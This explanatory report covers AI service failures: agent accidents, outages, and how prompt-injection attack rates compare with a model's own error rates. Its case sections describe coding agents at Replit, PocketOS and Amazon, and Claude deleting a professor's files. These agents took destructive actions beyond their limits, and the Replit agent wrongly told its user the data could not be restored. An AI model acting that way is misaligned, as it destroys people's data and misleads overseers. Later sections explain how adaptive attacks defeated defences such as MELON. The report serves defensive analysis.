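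Answers got worse again in the spring of 2026 because of changes to Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and users disliked the result. Second, software that should have cleared old reasoning once, after an idle hour, kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had started a task. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed this bug, and an unrelated display change hid it from most staff who tried the product. Third, an instruction to write briefly passed weeks of testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

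### Were the bugs a "normal accident"?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that systems with two properties will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the theory, explains that Perrow distinguished these accidents from ordinary component failures by whether the designers had anticipated how the failures would interact. He called the accidents "normal" because they result from the kind of system, and they may still be rare.

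The 2025 bugs fit the first property well. No engineer had expected a patch for one fault to conceal another, or a routine load-balancing change to multiply the effect of a routing error. Perrow also warned that precautions add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The December workaround is a much milder example. It made the servers more reliable for eight months but also made them harder to understand.

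The bugs are a poor example of tight coupling. AHRQ, a US health agency, says a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain time once it has started. Anthropic could have returned to its earlier software on any day, but for weeks its engineers did not know that they needed to. They then removed the source of the hardest bug by replacing the approximate shortcut with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency. The case supports Perrow's account of how complex systems surprise their operators more than it supports his pessimism about preventing accidents.

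### Agents with too much access

An agent can do damage in seconds if its permissions allow it. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions. That figure may be too high, because the company that paid for the survey sells security for AI agents. Still, several well-documented cases show how agents exceed their permissions.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, but the agent deleted data from his production database, the one that the live application used. It then told him that he could not restore the data, which was wrong, according to Fortune (2025). If Lemkin had believed it, he might not have tried to recover the data.

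Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the agent's part in the accident. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. Replit started to separate development and production databases automatically. NDTV reports that the company was also working on a mode that would let users plan changes with the agent without risking their code.

The deletion at PocketOS the following April was faster and had worse consequences. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, says a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The agent ran into a credential problem and decided to solve it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.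 It looked for an access token and, in an unrelated file, found one that Crane had created to manage web domains.

The agent used it to delete the production database and the attached backups in nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and started to rebuild the missing records from payments, calendars and emails.

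Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the main events but differs about the token. Crane says that Railway did not let customers restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, but that its website did not make this choice obvious and that Crane's token covered the whole account. Both may be partly right, because a token for the staging environment alone would have protected the production data, but none of the token types Abdelwahab describes was limited to managing domains.

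Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. Halamish and Tokarev, writing a month after the accident, still describe some of the data as permanently lost, but Railway was in a better position to know.

Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, according to which the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The recorded command and the token's permissions are more reliable evidence, because a model generates an explanation of its past actions in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not match what caused the action.

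### Leveson and the missing constraints

Investigators looking for a broken part at Railway would have had trouble finding one. The token was valid, the API carried out a properly formed request, and Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume would delete its backups. The trade magazine Control quotes Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied such accidents for decades, as saying that "increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed."

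Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* proposed treating safety as a problem of control. On this view, a system is safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain constraints, and an accident happens when a constraint is missing or not enforced. The investigator asks which constraints would have prevented the harm and who should have enforced them. Leveson objects to tracing a chain of events back to a "root cause" because the investigator chooses where to stop, as Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* notes.

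Applied to PocketOS, the method gives at least four constraints:

| Constraint | Why it did not hold | What Railway did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Work on staging cannot affect production | The agent could read a token that reached both | Recommended a connection that leaves no token on the user's disk |
| A token for managing domains cannot delete data | The token covered the whole account | Said it would make the scope of each token clearer |
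| No single request can erase data for good | The API deleted at once, while the dashboard waited 48 hours | Made the API wait 48 hours too |
| Backups outlast the data they protect | Deleting the volume also removed its backups from the customer's reach | Delayed the deletion of backups |

The table is more useful than blaming the agent, Crane or Railway, because any one of these constraints could have prevented the harm or greatly reduced it. It also explains why written rules did not help. PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's own instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands, but no other software enforced them.

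Still, "nothing failed" is not quite accurate, because the model did not follow an instruction it was given. The missing constraints are easy to list after the data are lost, but the method is harder to use in advance, when an engineer has to think of the constraints without knowing what will go wrong. It also does not estimate how likely each failure is.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon denies that its AI caused the accident.

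Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo responded that an AI agent made the error, even if a person could have made it too.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Badly configured permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent decided to carry it out. To find out whether using an agent made the accident more likely, Amazon would have to compare how often agents and engineers with the same permissions make destructive mistakes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the company said it had seen no evidence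 that such mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statement gives no rates. Amazon's main remedy, a compulsory second check before anyone gets access to production, should help whether or not agents make more of these mistakes.

### Preventing and undoing mistakes

In a staged release, a company gives new software to a small share of users before everyone else. This works best against faults that are easy to see. Suppose that 5% of a service's answers are normally poor, and a new fault spoils another 0.8%. Engineers would have to grade about 12,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the fault spoiled only 0.4%, they would need about 48,000 from each.

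Anthropic's small trial groups missed all three bugs in 2025. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service. After the 2026 problems, it added soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release. It also found that, given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 could detect the bug that cleared old reasoning when reviewing the faulty change, but Opus 4.6 could not. Automated review may therefore catch more such bugs as models improve.

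The most reliable way to prevent accidents with agents is to keep production credentials out of the environment where they work. Separate databases are not enough if the agent can find a key to both, as happened at PocketOS. Narrow permissions make an agent less convenient because it has to stop and ask when a job needs more access, which is probably why people keep giving agents broad permissions.

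Backups help only if the agent cannot delete them. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered everything because the storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

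Cross also recounts an unverified case from September in which a developer told an agent to change only a copy of some files. A link inside the copy led to the originals, and the agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of them in 103 seconds. It also deleted the developer's version history, which was on the same computer.

An obvious safeguard is to require a person's approval for irreversible actions, and some tools now do this. Prisma, which makes database tools, tells agents never to empty a database without a person's explicit confirmation, unless it is a temporary database made for the task. Its software also recognises several popular coding agents and enforces a version of this rule. Any such confirmation has to come through a channel the agent does not control, because an agent can also type "DELETE" into a box. People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions a day may also stop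 reading the requests.

Making an action reversible avoids that problem. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the accident, so a 48-hour delay would have given him plenty of time to cancel the deletion. But the delay also keeps data the customer wants to destroy, such as a leaked password file, on the server for two more days. A customer whose password has leaked should therefore cancel it first and not rely on deleting the file.

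### Openings for attackers

An accident can do further harm if an attacker finds what it exposed. DeepSeek's open database contained API keys that an intruder could have copied and used elsewhere, and closing the database would not have cancelled them. The release of Claude Code's source was less serious because it included no credentials. However, heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* notes that the code included the mechanisms for controlling permissions. Attackers could therefore study how the agent decides what it may do and look for weaknesses, though honest researchers could do the same and report what they found.

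Agents can create security weaknesses that are harder to notice. Halamish and Tokarev describe agents that bypass a restriction or take a developer's higher privileges to finish a job. If the job succeeds, people may not check what else the agent changed, and the extra access can remain until an intruder finds it months later. Investigators will then have trouble telling whether the intruder, an employee or an agent granted it.

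Even before the agent used the token at PocketOS, anyone who broke into that computer could have used it to delete the database in the same nine seconds. LiteLLM's advice to treat every exposed key as stolen therefore also applies after an accident, even if the logs show no sign of an intruder.

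## Why do AI services go down, and what happens when they do?

Published accounts of AI outages seldom mention an attacker. Most of these outages began when a service ran short of capacity, a part failed or somebody changed a working system. The same problems bring down ordinary websites, but AI services are less able to withstand them.

### Why AI services are fragile

A company that loses a web server can usually rent another within minutes. Replacing a machine that serves a large model is harder because it requires available GPUs, which are scarce and too expensive to leave idle in large numbers. Ranganathan and colleagues studied incidents on their own service at Microsoft and found that moving work off bad machines sped up recovery, but the supply of spare GPUs limited how much this helped.

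Even a spare GPU cannot help immediately, because it has to load the model first. Reading a hypothetical 1,000-gigabyte file of weights at 5 gigabytes a second takes 200 seconds, and users keep sending questions while it loads.

Long answers can also cause requests to fail. Web software often closes a connection if no data passes through it for a set time. In one Microsoft case, the front end timed out on long requests while the machines behind it were still working. Those machines later finished their answers successfully, but the users saw an error, and the service had spent GPU time on answers that nobody received. Users who tried again doubled the work. Microsoft's engineers reduced the problem with measures such as streaming, which keeps the connection active by sending an answer in pieces as the model writes it. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72%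 in February 2025 to 0.47% in March.

A provider's products also tend to share a login system, so a single fault there can lock users out of all of them.

### Two studies of Microsoft's incidents

Ranganathan and colleagues examined all 156 severe incidents on their service from April to June 2025. Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause. When the team labelled 31 of the incidents again as a check, about 90% of the labels matched.

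| Cause | Share of incidents | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted memory or computing capacity, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 20% | Wrong deployment settings, bad machines |
| Model configuration | 16% | Missing or wrong headers (the labels sent with a request) |
| Operations | 4% | Faulty rollouts, poorly set alerts |

The 60% includes incidents in which the engine ran out of resources, so it does not show that the engine's code was usually at fault. If an engine ran out of memory because too many users arrived at once, the team's rules put the incident under the engine, even if the underlying problem was a shortage of GPUs. When an incident had several causes, the engineers chose the one that came first in the written summary, so the shares partly depend on how their colleagues wrote them up.

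Automatic monitors caught 74% of the incidents before a customer complained. About 96% affected only one endpoint, so the rest of the service kept running. In 48% of cases, engineers only monitored the problem, often because it was already clearing up by itself. They changed code or settings in 28%, added capacity in 10%, restarted machines in 9% and sent traffic elsewhere in 4%. A quarter of the incidents in May took about 49 hours or more to bring under control.

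*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with the same number from its other cloud services. The study gave repair times in an undisclosed unit to keep Microsoft's real figures confidential.

| | Generative AI | Other cloud services |
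|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people found before monitors did | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |
| Incidents that engineers ended with an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

The AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control. Part of the gap is probably because the AI services were new, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. AI incidents took longer at every level of severity and for every type of repair, so a different mix of incidents does not explain the gap. Monitoring may have improved since, but the 26% that Microsoft's monitors missed in 2025 doesn't show whether it has, because that figure covers only severe incidents on one service.

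Chen and colleagues also studied a smaller set of severe incidents in detail. In 49.8% of them, the service was slow or failing, and in 35.7%, a model or the resources for it could not be deployed. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned invalid output without reporting an error. In some of these cases the answers were poor, and in others a content filter blocked harmless requests or let harmful text through. A worn-out GPU can also make a model produce gibberish.

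A monitor that checks only whether a server responds will miss these failures. Scheinert and colleagues cite a study of 929 bugs in five inference engines, in which over 35% caused symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or a program that hangs.

### How a missing database copy locked users out

OpenAI's outage of 4 February 2026 began that morning when its cloud provider took a database replica offline for scheduled maintenance. The replica was one of several read replicas, copies of a database that answer queries, which ChatGPT uses to check who its users are and whether they are logged in. According to OpenAI (2026), traffic moved to the remaining replicas, which slowed down and came under pressure from the number of connections. The services that check users' identity then started to fail. Some of the software that relied on those services resent its requests, which increased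 the load further.

Resending failed queries can quickly turn a small shortage of capacity into a large one. In a hypothetical service, four replicas can each answer 1,000 queries a second, and users send 3,200. When one replica goes offline, the other three can answer only 3,000, so 200 queries fail every second. If software resends each failed query a second later until it succeeds, the replicas receive 3,400 queries in the next second and 3,600 in the one after. By the sixtieth second they receive 15,000, five times what they can handle, although no more people are using the service.

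OpenAI's engineers added database connections and moved traffic away from the worst-hit clusters. Other services then needed time to scale back up. The outage lasted 53 minutes, and at its peak about 18% of requests worldwide failed. Many users saw error 403, which normally means the user lacks permission. The API stayed up, so the models themselves were evidently working.

This outage fits Perrow's idea of tight coupling better than Anthropic's 2025 bugs do, because retries can spread an overload before an engineer reads the first alert. The usual remedy is backoff, where software waits longer before each retry. OpenAI promised better backoff, more replica capacity and a login process that depends less on this database.

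### The same fault again

OpenAI had lost replicas before, in an outage on 21 November 2023. Its account of that outage gives no year, but Android Authority's *ChatGPT back up after hours long outage* (2023) quotes the same status message. The table lists ten other outages that OpenAI has explained publicly, with dates in Pacific time.

| Date | What started it | What users noticed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
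| 20 February 2023 | OpenAI's cloud provider serviced replicas that had no substitute | Every model failed | Nearly 3 hours, over 14 for some services |
| 21 November 2023 | Maintenance took down both of OpenAI's replicas | Up to 75% of ChatGPT requests failed | 3 h 33 min |
| 18 November 2025 | OpenAI's network supplier released a faulty configuration | Websites failed, mobile apps and API worked | 3 h 10 min |
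| 20 April 2026 | A brief fault overloaded OpenAI's login system | Errors and failed logins | 1 h 42 min |
| 2 June 2026 | OpenAI released a setting that used up shared capacity | Slow API, failed logins, rejected Codex requests | 2 h 15 min |
| 14 July 2026 | OpenAI routed too much web traffic to too few machines | ChatGPT's website failed | 40 min |
| 19 July 2026 | Cloud maintenance took down one of OpenAI's replicas | Conversations would not load | 57 min |
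| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI's supplier did unintended maintenance and restarted a database twice | New logins failed, logged-in users carried on | 32 min in two periods |
| 23 July 2026 | Network maintenance at OpenAI's supplier spread to the wrong devices | Errors in ChatGPT, Codex, API and files | 6 h 42 min, with a partial recovery |
| 25 July 2026 | OpenAI released an incompatible configuration | Errors in ChatGPT, Codex and API | 1 h 25 min in two periods |

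Counting the 4 February outage, six of the eleven began with maintenance and four with a configuration change. OpenAI did not blame an attacker or a model for any of them. Its status page lists far more incidents, so these eleven may not be typical.

After the November 2023 outage, OpenAI planned to review maintenance in advance and keep spare capacity ready. The loss of a single replica still caused problems in February 2026 and again in July, when automatic failover, the switch to a working substitute, moved too little traffic out of the affected region. OpenAI first promised to check explicitly that its services could survive losing a replica after the July incident. Its traffic had grown enormously since 2023, so spare capacity that was ample then could easily have been too small by 2026. A company can test whether it still has enough by deliberately switching off a replica at a quiet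 hour, with engineers standing by.

Several safeguards made matters worse. On 23 July the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks dropped legitimate traffic as the service was recovering, which caused a second wave of errors. Two days later, OpenAI's engineers removed the bad configuration, but an automated system reinstalled it because a bug had broken the block meant to keep it out.

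Error messages also misled people. On 2 June, Codex wrongly showed users an error for sending too many requests. In April, ChatGPT prompted some users to log in again while the login system was overloaded, and each new attempt could add to the load.

### How often services fail

Outage counts vary widely by source. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counts roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months, or 18 a month. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) uses the same status page but records between 30 and 36 a month from April to July 2026. At least one incident was open during 60% of hours in July and 9% in August, although the number of incidents fell only from 36 to 22. Pingoru includes incidents of any severity, and a small fault in one feature can stay open for days.

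*AIDA* (2026), a registry of outages at 30 AI providers, removes duplicates and separately counts incidents that mattered to developers and lasted between an hour and a day. From January 2025 to October 2026, it lists 303 such incidents at Anthropic, totalling 838 hours, and 175 at OpenAI, totalling 887 hours. Each total is a little over 5% of the period, but neither company was completely down for that long, since an incident may affect only one model or a minority of users.

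### 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all began having errors within an hour and a half on 3 September 2026. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* dates the first errors at Anthropic to about 13:23 UTC and those at SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, to 13:30. OpenAI's began at about 14:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI had applied a fix by 15:17, but ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex had more errors later. Claude had recovered by 16:16. Grok was down for 3 hours and 37 minutes, the longest of the confirmed outages in eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage.

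The three companies gave different explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier. SpaceXAI said that its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had failed and apologised to its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*).

Anthropic, one of those partners, agreed in May 2026 to use the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use it to answer subscribers' requests. A larger site in the same city serves Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Claude and Grok failed within seven minutes of each other, so the Memphis outage probably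 contributed to both failures. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Anthropic did not confirm the link at the time.

The evidence linking OpenAI's outage to the other two is much weaker. Epoch AI does not list OpenAI as a user of either site, OpenAI's errors started more than an hour later, and the company described a different fault. The public status pages for Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds and for the network company Cloudflare showed no major failure. When Xinhua published its report, nobody had confirmed a common cause for all three outages.

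Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. It is much less unusual for two of them to have problems together. The AIDA period lasted 16,056 hours, so if OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents had fallen at random, they would have overlapped for about

838 × 887 / 16,056 ≈ 46 hours.

The real overlap is probably larger, because both companies are busiest during the American working day. Most of these incidents were smaller than those on 3 September, but the timing alone is still weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic shared a fault.

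### Dependence and losses

Some organisations already treat AI as a basic utility. On 3 September, Duke University's IT office posted updates about ChatGPT and Claude on its status page (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026) and told people with continuing problems to contact its service desk.

The Next Web reports that OpenAI has 900 million weekly users, about 10 million of whom use its agents. An outage interrupts a chatbot conversation, but it can leave an agent's job half done. For example, an agent might have cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one, and someone then has to work out where it stopped.

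Both Microsoft studies mention financial losses but give no figures. A company can make a rough estimate. If 200 programmers who cost $100 an hour lose a quarter of their output for three hours, the outage costs $15,000. The cost is lower if they make up some of the work later, and could be much higher if they miss a deadline.

A provider can also lose computing capacity without any technical fault. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Elon Musk on SpaceXAI's agreement with Anthropic. Musk reserved the right to take the computing capacity back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

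Physical damage could take far longer to fix than a bad configuration, which engineers can reverse. In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of the web host OVHcloud's data centres in Strasbourg, and some customers lost data permanently because their backups were on the same site. An AI provider can store copies of its weights in several cities, but it can't copy its GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 2 data centre cost $35.8 billion to build and equip, and few companies could quickly find as much computing capacity elsewhere.

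### Switching to another provider

A business can protect itself against many of these outages by arranging failover to a second AI provider. On 4 February, for instance, a company whose staff could not log in to ChatGPT could have switched them to Claude. Failover works best when the two providers have little in common.

On 3 September, customers who had chosen Claude as their backup for ChatGPT had trouble with both between 14:43 and 15:17 UTC. Those who paired Claude with Grok may have bought two services that depended on the same data centres. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault brings down systems that were supposed to back each other up. Customers cannot easily guard against this, because providers do not always disclose whose data centres they use.

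The second provider also needs enough spare capacity to take on the extra requests. If a provider that normally handles 60,000 requests a second fails, and its rival can take only 10,000 more, the rival won't be able to serve five out of six displaced requests. Customers who have reserved capacity should do better, but they have to pay for it all year.

Failover software has its own faults. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, describes simple failover programs that set off storms of retries or corrupt a task's record. The most dangerous failures are mostly silent, because the program receives the standard success code along with damaged content. An agent could, for example, order a payment through one provider, lose the connection before the confirmation arrives, and order it again through another. Designers can prevent this by giving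 each payment a unique number, so the bank's software ignores the second order.

Prompts tuned for one model can give poor results with a backup model, which may also be easier to hijack because models differ widely in their resistance to prompt injection. The second provider will also hold some of the customer's data and issue its own keys, both of which a thief could steal.

Some customers can keep using the same model by buying it from another company. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's GPT models through its own cloud, so they should keep working there when OpenAI's login system fails. AIDA lists only 41 incidents for Microsoft's service and its Amazon equivalent combined, and none of them both mattered to developers and lasted between an hour and a day. However, AIDA could verify only 22 of the 41 from primary sources, and the two cloud companies may publish less about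 their outages than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

An organisation that cannot wait for any provider to recover can keep a smaller open model on its own machines. Its answers will usually be worse, and someone has to maintain hardware that may sit idle for months, but the model will still run when the internet connection is down.

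## How do these risks differ from a model's own errors?

"Programming Satan's Computer" (Anderson and Needham, 1995) is about the messages that computers exchange to prove their identity to each other. Experts kept finding flaws in well-known exchanges years after they were published, even though an exchange may have only two to five messages, because an opponent on the network could alter any message at will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", on which a program has to cope only with random errors and mistakes.

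A model's own errors mostly happen by chance, as do outages caused by worn-out parts, but attackers look for a system's weakest point. Accidents fit neither pattern well, because people keep changing the system in which they happen. A company that ranks all of these risks by past frequency will probably misjudge the risk of attacks and accidents.

### One input in a million

Suppose a model fails on one in a million of the requests that ordinary users send. Ten million requests will produce about 10 failures, scattered among unrelated people. Another ten million might produce 6 or 15, but very rarely more than 20. If each failure costs $1,000 to fix, the operator can set aside $20,000 and expect it to be enough.

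An attacker who finds one of the failing inputs can reuse it at will, and sending it 10,000 times can produce 10,000 failures. The rate of one in a million then indicates only how long it would take to find such an input by random search, which attackers seldom use. They also may not have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email that is sent to a thousand inboxes and contains a hidden instruction, which hijacks every vulnerable agent that summarises the email.

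The harm per failure also differs. When the hospital's assistant miscalculates a dose on its own, the result may be too high, too low or so absurd that any nurse would notice. Someone who deliberately alters the guideline can choose a dose that looks normal but is high enough to injure a child. The hospital can estimate the harm from model errors by multiplying the number of requests by the failure rate and the average harm per failure. For attacks, it has to consider whether anyone would find an attempt worthwhile, and then assume close to the worst harm that person could do.

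Random testing works well for a model's own errors. If testers draw n requests at random from real traffic, a model with a failure rate of r will answer them all correctly with probability (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the assistant gets 3,000 randomly chosen doses right, the hospital can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take three million requests with known answers, which few hospitals could assemble. The result also no longer holds once doctors start to ask different questions or the developer updates the model.

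### Success over many attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and 87% for two hundred. Users might be happy with an assistant that answers 99% of their questions correctly, but a filter that stops 99% of attacks would let in most attackers who tried a hundred times.

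Some real figures appear in system cards, where developers describe their tests of a new model. The Fable 5.1 card dates from September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a VentureBeat article give figures for two older Claude models. All of these tests used prompt injection.

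| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Success within that number | Formula predicts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, working through a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% | Anthropic, September |
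| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, with an extra filter | 2.05% | 200 | 45% | 98% | Anthropic, September |

The tests differed, so the rows are not a ranking of the models. The formula is right only for Fable 5.1 on mixed tasks, and that figure rests on five successes in 7,124 runs. It may also make the model look safer than it is, because the attacks came from public contests in which people tried to hijack other models, and Anthropic acknowledges that models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them. Fable 5.1 is also no longer the newest version, since Anthropic announced its successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

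The last row shows why the formula usually overestimates attackers' success. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker called Shade 200 times on each of 40 coding tasks, 8,000 attempts in all. The extra filter looked for injected instructions in whatever the model's tools returned. About 164 attempts got through, all in 18 of the tasks. The formula assumes that all tasks are equally vulnerable, so it predicts that Shade would have broken about 39.

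In a simpler example, one of ten companies lets in 10% of attempts and the other nine let in none, so the average is 1%. Someone who makes 100 attempts on a company picked at random will get in about 10% of the time, not the 63% expected if every company let in 1%, because only the weak company can be broken into. But someone who spreads the 100 attempts evenly over all ten has a 65% chance of breaking into the weak one. A low average should reassure a company only if it has reason to think it is not the weak one.

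Attempts also affect each other's chances of success, which the formula ignores. A defender who notices fifty strange emails from one address can block the fifty-first, but an attacker who studies the failures can write a more convincing email.

The probability p that a prompt injection attempt succeeds also depends on where the model is used. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but the same attack often worked when the model operated a computer through its screen. Customers need figures for the kind of work their agent will do, but may not find them. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents from the spring of 2026, only Anthropic's showed how the attack success rate rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt injection results.

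### Attackers who adapt

An attack's success rate can jump because the attacker improves, whereas an error rate measured on random requests does not jump like this unless the requests or the model change. Gray Swan trained the first version of its attacker, Shade, on the 40 coding tasks using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 without the extra filter, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 2.68% with the first version to 90.93% with the second. For Fable 5.1 it rose from 9.26% to 56.87%, so Fable 5.1 looked weaker than Opus 5 against the first version but stronger against the second.

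Anthropic calls the conditions of the second test highly permissive, because the attacker had practised on the same tasks that Gray Swan used to score it. Criminals rarely know a target that well, so the 90.93% figure does not predict how often real attacks would succeed. But the earlier figure of 2.68% evidently depended on the attacker at least as much as on the model.

Nasr and colleagues beat most of the 12 published defences they tried with tailored attacks, and their work shows how an attacker adapts. In most of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several texts, scores them by how well they work on the target, and uses the best to write the next batch.

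One of the defences they broke, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. A standard set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the loop found texts that succeeded more than 95% of the time. A typical one presented the malicious step as a check required before the user's request could go ahead. Repeating the request does not help against this, because the malicious step appears to be part of carrying it out.

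Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text and not from the user, so MELON flags it. The attacking program beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked. When the researchers gave it full information, it soon wrote instructions that told the model to ignore them if it was only summarising a file. The planted tool call then appeared only in the first run, so MELON did not flag it, and the success rate rose to 95%.

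In an online contest with more than 500 participants, human attackers found a way through every time on a selected group of tasks and defences, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against human attackers.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Willison (2026) likewise does not accept 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts as a guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. Under the rule of three, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only if the next attacker resembles the earlier ones. Willison concedes that training models to resist these attacks seems to make the attacks much harder, but he still advises against using a model where a single injection could do irreversible damage.

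These experiments are less useful for judging how much effort an attack would take. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A defence that takes a day of GPU time to beat would fail their test, but a thief with easier targets might not bother with it. The researchers recommend keeping filters as one layer of protection because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

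### How changes alter the odds of an accident

Although nobody plans accidents, their past frequency is a poor guide to future risk when the system keeps changing. A company that has run for 1,000 days without losing a database could apply the rule of three and put the risk below 0.3% a day, but this treats the days as repeated trials of one system. If the company released new software on most of those days, it ran hundreds of slightly different systems, and its record mainly describes systems it has since replaced. PocketOS could not have used years without a deletion to estimate the risk from the first agent that could read the wrong token.

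Accident risk is better estimated per change than per day. Suppose that each change has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious accident. A team that makes 20 changes a month then has about a 10% chance of an accident that month. If coding agents help the team make 100 changes, the chance rises to 39%, even if each change is as careful as before. An average rate still leaves out large differences between changes, since a new button colour is much less dangerous than a new rule for deleting backups.

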